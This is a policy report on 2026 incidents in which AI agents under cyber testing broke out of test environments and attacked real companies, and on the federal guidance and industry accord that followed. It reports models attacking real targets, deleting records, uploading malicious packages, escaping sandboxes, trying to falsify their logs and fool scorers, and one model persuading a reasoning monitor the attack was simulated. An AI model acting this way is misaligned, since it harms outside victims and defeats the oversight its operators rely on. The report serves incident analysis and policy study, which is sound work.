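OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped its cyber tests that day, and by July 24 had identified three incidents in about 141,000 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them on July 30. All three happened in exercises that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that builds and runs cyber tests. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

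Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was meant to attack, so it attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, and the model then entered that company's other systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

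In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported that it had found nothing else as serious.

Meta's case reached the public through the press. Mann, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed that a model had exploited a flaw in an outside service, and it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the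 statement brief and vague. According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular.

Dates in the table come from the companies' own statements where possible, because some published tallies are by security vendors, which have products to sell. The last column counts from the date of the incident, not the date the company discovered it.

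| Case | When it happened | Who was affected | Who disclosed it | Days until the affected party or government was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three models | Earliest in April 2026 | Three organizations | Anthropic, July 30 | 88 to 117 for an April incident; Anthropic had not reached one of the three by July 30 |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Unnamed third parties | Anthropic, September 9 | At least 182 |
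| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | — | One unnamed company | The Information, then Meta, early August | — |
| Google, Gemini | May 2026 | Three companies | Press report, confirmed by Google | — |
| Australian Medicare portal | — | Portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme | — | 84 |

The ranges for Anthropic are calculated because the company gave only the month of the earliest incidents. It sent its notices on July 27. It found the January incident in August, so it could not have told anyone about that one earlier. The date of the September disclosure comes from Infosecurity Magazine.

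On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured network cannot explain this incident.

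### Why the affected companies heard so late

Most of the delay came before anyone at the AI companies noticed a problem. Anthropic sent its notices within three days of identifying the first three incidents, but at least one had happened about three months earlier. Neither of the two organizations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. In a September 2 letter, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. He also pressed the company again on whether there were other incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

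A reporting deadline would do little to shorten this kind of delay if it ran only from when a company discovered the harm. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on July 20, the day it found the evidence. That was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, yet OpenAI would have met a 72-hour deadline counted from discovery. Such a rule could even reward companies for monitoring their tests poorly, because they would find fewer incidents that they had to report.

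The result is different if the duty covers near misses. On July 5 OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. A 72-hour deadline from that day would have expired on July 8, three days before the break-in. If the clock had started when an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet in late May, the report would have been due more than a month before the break-in. An early report would have given the warning to people who had no stake in finishing the test. It might not have prevented anything, because someone would still have had to read it, grasp its importance and persuade or order OpenAI to keep the tests switched off.

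### Why politicians paid attention

The incidents had victims outside the AI companies. For years, AI companies had published accounts of worrying behavior in their own test environments, and skeptics could answer that nobody had been hurt. This time, Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, and at least one of the organizations in Anthropic's account didn't know that an intruder was in its customer-facing systems. Schneier, a security expert, argued that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

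New disclosures followed the Hugging Face attack in late July, August and September. Congress therefore saw repeated incidents, which open a policy window more often than a single one does. The disclosures also made it harder to blame the problem on one careless company. In an August 7 letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cited the repeated failures as evidence of serious problems with the industry's testing norms. It called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties before something worse happened.

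Legislators also objected to late and partial disclosure. Casar sent Anthropic questions on August 10, and in September he wrote that the company had not fully answered most of them and had withheld the logs he asked for. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its commercial models would have prevented the incidents, and Casar objected that no outsider could check this without the logs. Anthropic has since given METR broader access than OpenAI did, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information. But METR's investigation still depends on Anthropic's consent, which is the main argument for proposals to make such investigations compulsory.

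Other facts made the incidents easier to dismiss. Nobody died, and the known damage was modest for security breaches at well-known companies. The harm to Hugging Face's customers was limited to five datasets. In the three incidents disclosed in July, the Claude models got in mostly through weak passwords and other basic flaws that human hackers exploit every day.

The number of companies also overstates the number of separate failures. Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents, so one contractor's mistakes may account for much of the apparent pattern. A legislator who opposes new regulation can reasonably say that AI companies need to supervise their contractors better and already have good reason to do so without a new law. Senator Blunt Rochester anticipated this argument in her letter, calling misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high", but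 a configuration error is still less frightening than an AI system escaping.

### Loss of control or poor test security

Anthropic at first favored the less frightening explanation. In July it described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model act as its developers intend. The company had instructed the models to break into something and wrongly told them that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. A person given the same instructions might also have attacked the wrong target. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to build better test environments, check that they are closed, and monitor what happens inside them.

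Hugging Face's experience somewhat supports this view. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents were pursuing a narrow goal that OpenAI had given them, a good test score, and ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products. There is no evidence that they were seeking money, power or freedom.

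Anthropic withdrew its first explanation in September, after testing it. Researchers restarted the models from various points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it mistook them for a simulation, clearer signs that they were real should have stopped it. Given those signs, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause real harm, but it generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance in the original incident, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about harm to others. It also said that it should not have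 relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

These experiments are limited because Anthropic ran them on its own models, and the models may behave differently in a reconstruction than in the real world. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic still does not know what caused the behavior. It also pointed out that the models had worked alone, had not hidden what they did, and would probably not have caused these incidents if the test environments had been properly closed.

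The behavior of OpenAI's agents is harder to blame on a bad setup. They found previously unknown flaws in the software that separated them from the internet, rather than using a connection left open by accident. They also organized in large numbers and looked for ways to falsify their records. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and suggested that there might not be another. That prediction goes well beyond the evidence, and later disclosures are a reason to doubt it. The "warning shot" description is better supported, since hundreds of agents acted against their operator's limits for days without the operator's knowledge.

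Both explanations are right in the Hugging Face case. Poor security gave the agents the opportunity to attack another company, particularly when OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, but it does not explain why they took that opportunity. The Meta and Google cases provide much less evidence about control, because few details are public about how those models behaved once they were online.

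A rule that requires closed test environments would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, and a stricter one might have stopped OpenAI's agents. Neither rule would help once a model has legitimate internet access, as Mythos 5 had in the British test and as many commercial agents have every day. Safety then depends on the model's own behavior and on the systems that monitor it. Anthropic tested its monitors on the July incidents and found that the new live ones, which block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behavior. But a separate set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that none of it was real.

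## The federal guidance of October 2026 on AI agent incidents

On October 16, 2026, 88 days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, NIST, NSA and CISA issued joint guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It gives organizations that train or test AI agents ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The trade publication CyberScoop, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, called it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on isolating AI models during tests. If the practices had existed in the spring of 2026 and OpenAI had followed them, it would have had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face.

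### Who the guidance is for

The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but said the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, a description that closely fits OpenAI's July test.

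The ten practices fall into five stages taken from ordinary cybersecurity: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies drew heavily on Special Publication 800-61, the general guide to handling cyber incidents that NIST (2025) had revised 18 months earlier. The technical safeguards, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and monitoring what it does, are also mostly familiar, but the agencies assume that agents will often find and exploit any weakness.

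### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight. A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and doesn't require an outside victim. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

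A control incident is caused by an AI system, whereas federal law defines a cybersecurity incident by what happens to information or a computer system, such as a loss of confidentiality. The same event can be both. The July break-in was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. Other control incidents involve no hacking, such as when an agent moves money, operates machinery or contacts outsiders without authorization. The distinction matters for reporting because CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incidents, requires the victim to report, while advice on control incidents is directed at the company running the agent.

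"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page or document that an agent will read. An attacker can also tamper with a model so that it misbehaves when given a certain signal. The agencies treat the resulting actions in both cases as instructed, so the definition excludes them.

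This exclusion follows a division that NIST staff proposed at a workshop in May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Existing security guides cover how to find an attacker who has hijacked an agent and close the way in. If there is no attacker, the developer has to work out why its model acted as it did and may have to change how it trains the model. The October practices therefore include advice on recovering from an incident during training without reinforcing the behavior or making it harder to detect.

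The line can be hard to draw in practice. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article that a security vendor sponsored, argues that investigators often don't know an agent's intent when an incident occurs. They have its credentials, its permissions and a log of its actions. This matters little while the definition only guides a company's own response, since shutting the agent down makes sense either way. It would matter more if a law or contract copied the definition, because a company could then avoid a reporting duty by blaming an outside prompt.

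Badly designed tests raise a similar difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic presumably never meant the task to include a real company, and the agencies' definition covers implicit limits, so the attack would probably count as a control incident, even though Anthropic could have argued that it had instructed the attack. The agencies' examples of control incidents also include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error. Companies still have to decide for themselves which actions are "significant", because the agencies left a common severity score to future work.

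### Outside auditors and the decision to resume

The agencies advise developers to have independent auditors and evaluators assess their controls, monitoring and incident-detection procedures. This is part of preparing for incidents, so the outsiders would look for gaps before an agent found them. The agencies also cover reviews after an incident, like METR and Redwood Research's examination of OpenAI's agents after the break-in. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices for preserving logs that agents cannot tamper with, having people verify the key facts, and cross-checking the evidence with models from a different model family. Those checks would have been useful at OpenAI, where some agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

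The guidance gives auditors no right of access. A developer can still choose the auditor, limit the dates it may examine and decide what it may publish, as OpenAI did in August. Hiring outside evaluators can also add risk. One such contractor, Irregular, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents. The agencies do recommend that developers share lessons with the companies that provide their tests and infrastructure.

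The guidance gives more specific advice on leadership. Before a training run, test or deployment, a developer should carry out a structured risk assessment, though one assessment can cover several runs. It should start or resume the work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. After an incident, it should rebuild the affected systems from versions it has verified, fix or report the weaknesses the agent exploited, and confirm that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, and document the decision to resume and the risk it has accepted.

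A written decision makes it harder for a company to restart a test by default, or on the advice of whoever is on call. It also creates evidence that a regulator or court could later use. But a lawyer on a task force of NIST's AI consortium, writing in National Law Review, advises companies to consider running their investigations under a lawyer's direction so that legal privilege can protect the reports, which would keep some of the most useful records from outsiders. The leaders who sign off are also judging their own company's work. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided when similar reactors could restart, while the October guidance leaves the equivalent decision to the developer.

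### Notice to victims, government and the public

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. A developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including companies whose systems the agents only passed through on the way to another target. It should give those companies' security staff timelines and transcripts. It should also set up a channel for outsiders to report that one of its agents may have attacked them. The channel addresses a problem Hugging Face had in July, when it knew that an AI system had broken in but not whose it was.

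The agencies advise developers to meet any legal reporting duties first, then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to two government bodies, CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it compromised. An ordinary breach report might never mention that an agent had ignored its instructions, which is what other developers most need to know. The request for near misses also matters because many of them have no victim who could report them.

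The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. A company can easily justify a delay under that wording, since it may need time to fix a flaw before describing it. It may also want to delay for reasons unrelated to security, such as a product launch.

### The practices applied to the Hugging Face break-in

On May 8 an OpenAI agent tried to get around a block on internet access, which was arguably a near miss. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet. That looks like a control incident, even though no outsider is known to have been harmed by then. In late June the agents took over a shared internal service, which was clearly a control incident. At each point, a company following the October practices would have stopped the affected agents, paused similar ones and checked whether those had done the same. It would also have offered CAISSI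 and the NSA an account of what had happened. In the first two cases, it would have made that offer more than a month before the break-in.

The advice on resuming work would probably have mattered most. OpenAI let cyber tests resume on July 7, and by the next day agents were reaching the internet again. Replaying the June takeover against the repaired systems might have shown that the repairs were inadequate. But a replay is much less likely to expose a new route, and these agents were good at finding flaws that nobody knew about. A sign-off by senior leaders might not have helped much either. OpenAI has said that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating, so they could have accepted the risk because they misjudged it.

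The practices would have changed less after July 20, because OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public promptly once it had found the evidence. The guidance would also have called on OpenAI to share transcripts with Hugging Face's investigators and notify the four other online services where the agents had used accounts.

The guidance would not have legally required OpenAI to do anything by any date. The agencies remind developers of existing reporting duties, including those to CISA, but CIRCIA's reporting duties were not in force in July.

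### What was already under way

NIST had begun work on AI incidents well before the break-in. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, CISA issued a 33-page playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents (Smith, 2025, *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to help build AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. By the end of March 2026, NIST had a web page inviting people to a workshop on the subject.

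The workshop took place on May 14, six days after OpenAI's agent first tried to get around its internet block. More than 400 people participated. A Hugging Face employee sat on a panel about who is responsible for what when AI agents cause an incident. One speaker was from CrowdStrike, the security firm that OpenAI later hired to check its findings about the break-in.

The government had issued advice on AI agents before October, although National Law Review described the October document as the first effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agentic systems. Around the start of May, the United States and four allies released guidance on how to design, develop, deploy and operate agents securely in critical infrastructure and defense (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). They advised organizations to introduce agents gradually and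 under human oversight. The October practices focus on a narrower problem, incidents during training and testing.

The incidents seem to have changed NIST's priorities. In May, Raunak and Cihon planned two streams of work, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. Their examples of malfunction included invented facts, excessive flattery of users, failures in critical infrastructure, and "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured. OpenAI's agents were doing something close to reward hacking when they tried to fool the scorer. But the slides did not cover agents escaping from a test and breaking into another company, a problem that had its own document by October.

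NIST has yet to carry out much of its original plan. It published its report on the workshop, NIST Internal Report 8621, in the fall. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intends to revise Special Publication 800-61 to cover AI. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST may also update its guide to keeping computer logs, though workshop participants pointed out that the prompts and outputs investigators need may contain sensitive information. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that participants wanted better evidence standards, partly because an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident. The road map sets no deadlines for this work.

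A document on escaping agents came out within three months of the break-in, while the broader revision that NIST had been discussing since May has no due date. That contrast is the best evidence that the incidents sped up the guidance, but it is circumstantial. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented the practices as building on the May workshop and advancing the Action Plan. Both explanations can be true, because in Kingdon's terms, specialists were already working on a proposal when a problem made part of it urgent.

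NIST's AI consortium also has a new group, Task Group 8, that works on what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. MeriTalk described the group as planned, but its members had already given feedback on the October practices before publication. It is supposed to bring together organizations that develop and test highly capable agents. These organizations know the most about the problem, but strict advice would also burden them.

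### Whether the guidance neglects victims

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security vendor Mitiga, objects that the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organizations that train or test agents, rather than for victims. He counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions that four developers had disclosed between July and October, and estimated the true number at over 80. About half reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time. His company has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims to buy protection, and the higher figure is his own tally.

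The complaint is only partly fair, because the notification practices are meant to help victims. But a victim also needs to know how to protect itself when the developer notices nothing. The TechRadar article recommends keeping security logs for longer, and recent delays support that. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI notified Australia about the intrusion into its Medicare portal after 84 days. A victim that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had little left to examine in either case.

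The article also criticizes the agencies for leaving agents' accounts and access tokens off their monitoring list. NIST's principles on agent identity, published 11 days after the key practices, cover some of what was left out. Participants at the May workshop discussed stronger contract terms on incident notices, but those would help a vendor's customers, not outsiders whose systems an agent happens to reach.

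### Speed, flexibility and enforcement

Voluntary guidance is quick to write and easy to change. The agencies took 88 days, while the fastest of the accident-driven laws discussed earlier, the drug act of 1938, took 257. The agencies also expect new technical solutions to change how companies carry out the practices, and that caution seems justified. Anthropic revised its explanation of its incidents between July and September, so a binding rule written in August might have covered the network connections but not the models' behavior.

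But this argument is much stronger for technical safeguards than for notification. The best way to contain an agent may change within a year, but victims will still need to know when someone has taken their credentials. Congress could require prompt notice without settling any difficult technical question, and leave containment methods to guidance that NIST can revise.

Because the October practices are voluntary, the companies that most need them can ignore them. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That could put pressure on developers, but only if customers, insurers and courts adopt a text that the agencies say is not legal or compliance guidance.

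Even binding rules are not always followed. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* describes an inspector general's audit of a CISA directive that ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt cloud security measures. Of the 102 agencies, 88 missed the June 2025 deadline, and CISA had no legal power to make them comply. A mandatory standard for AI developers would need an enforcer with more authority than CISA has over other agencies.

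### The center that would receive the reports

CAISSI is an unlikely candidate for that role at its present size. On $10 million a year, it could struggle even to analyze voluntary reports if companies sent many of them. In May, before the incidents became public, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that CAISSI lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies, though its new agreements with developers might make testing easier (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Those agreements give it access to models, but it would also need people to read thousands of pages of agent transcripts. The METR and Redwood researchers needed six days at OpenAI to study one incident, even with AI models to help them.

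The center also still lacks its own statute. In September 2024, the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish a center for AI reliability within NIST, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Representative Obernolte, who sits on the committee, revived the idea in his discussion draft.

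## The White House accord and the companies' own commitments

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising President Trump some of the same safeguards that NIST, NSA and CISA included in the practices they published 17 days later. The signing came 71 days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The accord is one page long and has no legal force. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took it as a sign that the United States would keep letting the largest developers regulate themselves.

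### What the six companies promised

Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and executives from AMD and Palantir as attendees who did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon both train their own models, so the accord leaves out two companies that a law on frontier developers could well cover.

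The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also agreed to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team is to check that these controls work and fix any problems, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" is to assess them separately. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive reports from everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

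The break-ins evidently influenced the accord's wording. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) connected the clause on hacking with the companies' recent incidents. But the companies were also thinking about regulation. Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) cited a source who said that Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the major companies could accept, and sent other executives a draft before the White House meeting.

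### An auditor without criteria

The accord's layers of oversight resemble those that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires for large listed companies in the United States. These companies must maintain internal controls over their accounts, pay an outside auditor to test those controls, and have independent directors oversee the auditor. But the accord lacks the rules that apply to financial auditors, who need a license, compare the accounts with published accounting rules, and sign an opinion that investors can read. It also has no equivalent of the board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that inspects audit firms.

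Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The outside auditor only has to judge whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so a developer with weak controls would pass if they worked as designed. The companies also did not promise to publish the results, so customers and competitors may never learn which controls an auditor examined or what it found.

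An executive at the audit firm A-LIGN argued for auditing rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), saying that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. His firm would benefit from such rules, but the problem is real. Without a common standard, a company that can choose its auditor has a reason to pick one that is cheap and easily satisfied, and a careful auditor that reports serious problems risks losing the client.

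The accord's scope is also unclear. It addresses companies "training and deploying frontier models" but sets no threshold for what counts as a frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that far more companies deploy such models than train them, and that it is not yet clear whether the deployers will adopt the accord.

### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

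President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton used to chair the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), so he has experience of audits and corporate disclosure. His current job, coordinating the intelligence agencies, gives him no regulatory power over AI companies.

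Clayton leads the force with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent would also be members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The president said the force would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

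The force adopted its charter on October 15. This gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks.

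For two months, the accord had no deadlines. On December 3, officials and the six companies agreed on several, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. Each company will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

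These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies have a month longer to adopt minimum standards than to hire auditors, so an auditor could start work before there are standards to measure the controls against. The standards are also internal, so they could differ among the six companies.

The Justice Department may give the accord some indirect legal weight. Its own task force, announced in November, will develop guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures in AI cases, according to National Law Review. Federal prosecutors already consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to bring charges. If the guidance treats the accord's four layers as signs of a good program, a company that ignored them might find it harder to win leniency after a crime. The department hasn't said it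 will do this.

### What the accord would have changed at OpenAI

If OpenAI had signed the accord in the spring of 2026, the promise about hacking would have mattered most. It is broad enough to cover an experiment on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI would arguably have broken it when agents reached the internet in May, and more clearly when they took over an internal service in June. But under the accord, a company that breaks this promise only has to fix the problem. OpenAI would not have had to stop the test, report the takeover to the government, or warn Hugging Face after the break-in.

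OpenAI already had some version of the internal layers, including a board-level safety committee since 2024. But in June neither the staff on call nor their managers recognized how serious the problem was, and directors depend on what managers tell them. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, an Associated Press report, noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

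An outside auditor might have helped, depending on the timing of the audit. About nine weeks passed between the first attempt to get around the internet block and the break-in, so an auditor who visited once a year would probably have missed the whole period. An auditor who read the recent alerts in early July might have questioned the decision to resume testing on July 7.

The accord required nothing of OpenAI in July because it had not been written yet. Its first deadline falls 173 days after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

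### Pauses, embedded evaluators and safety cases

Some steps the companies took on their own went further than the accord. Anthropic stopped its external cyber tests in July and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

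Twenty-three days after that restart, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past an internet traffic filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India linked this pause to the chatbot episode, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed U.S. government websites. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

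These pauses show that a developer can stop valuable work within days when its leaders want to, but also the weakness of leaving the decision to them. OpenAI decided what each pause covered and when it was safe to restart, and no law gave an outsider a say. The August restart may have been reasonable on the evidence available, but for the second time that summer, another agent reached the internet after OpenAI resumed work.

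Embedded evaluators could make such decisions less private. In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised to match it. Unlike the METR and Redwood researchers, who arrived after the break-in, a permanent evaluator could have seen the agents' notes to one another in May. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticize it, and the pledge doesn't give the evaluator power to stop a test.

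OpenAI has also proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For an agent test, the developer might have to list every route to the internet, show how it had closed or monitored each one, and explain what would happen if a barrier failed. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer from critics, who usually have to prove that a test is dangerous.

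British regulators have long experience with safety cases. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit one, and a government regulator had to accept it before a platform could operate. But a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. A government-commissioned review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

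OpenAI might have made a similar mistake in July. On July 7 it believed it had fixed the weaknesses its agents had used, so it could have written a persuasive safety case. An independent reviewer with time to attack the argument would have been more useful than the document alone. The proposal's value therefore depends heavily on who has to approve the safety case and whether they can reject it.

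### Whether a pledge can bind a company

The FTC can sometimes punish a company for breaking a promise. Under a 1983 policy statement, it treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled by accepting an order on its future conduct. The FTC later found that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

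The same case shows how slow this route is. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so the large penalty came only after an order and a second violation. The accord would also be hard to enforce. A company could argue that "robust" controls are a matter of opinion, or that no customer chose a chatbot because of the accord. A more specific claim, such as that test models have no internet access, would give the FTC a better case. The agency has already opened an inquiry into several developers, but its chairman also helps lead the force that is carrying out the accord. He might be reluctant to declare that the president's signature agreement had misled the public, or he might be especially keen to show that it can be enforced.

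Reputational pressure can work faster, but only if outsiders learn what happened. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes 59 public incidents, collected by Manifold Security, in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12 percent with the exact model and version. Manifold sells AI security, and its list leaves out incidents that stayed secret, so it cannot show how often companies disclose. Even so, the list suggests that business customers would struggle to compare developers' safety records. Large customers can demand better information in their contracts, but the harm to Hugging Face came from a test that no customer had bought.

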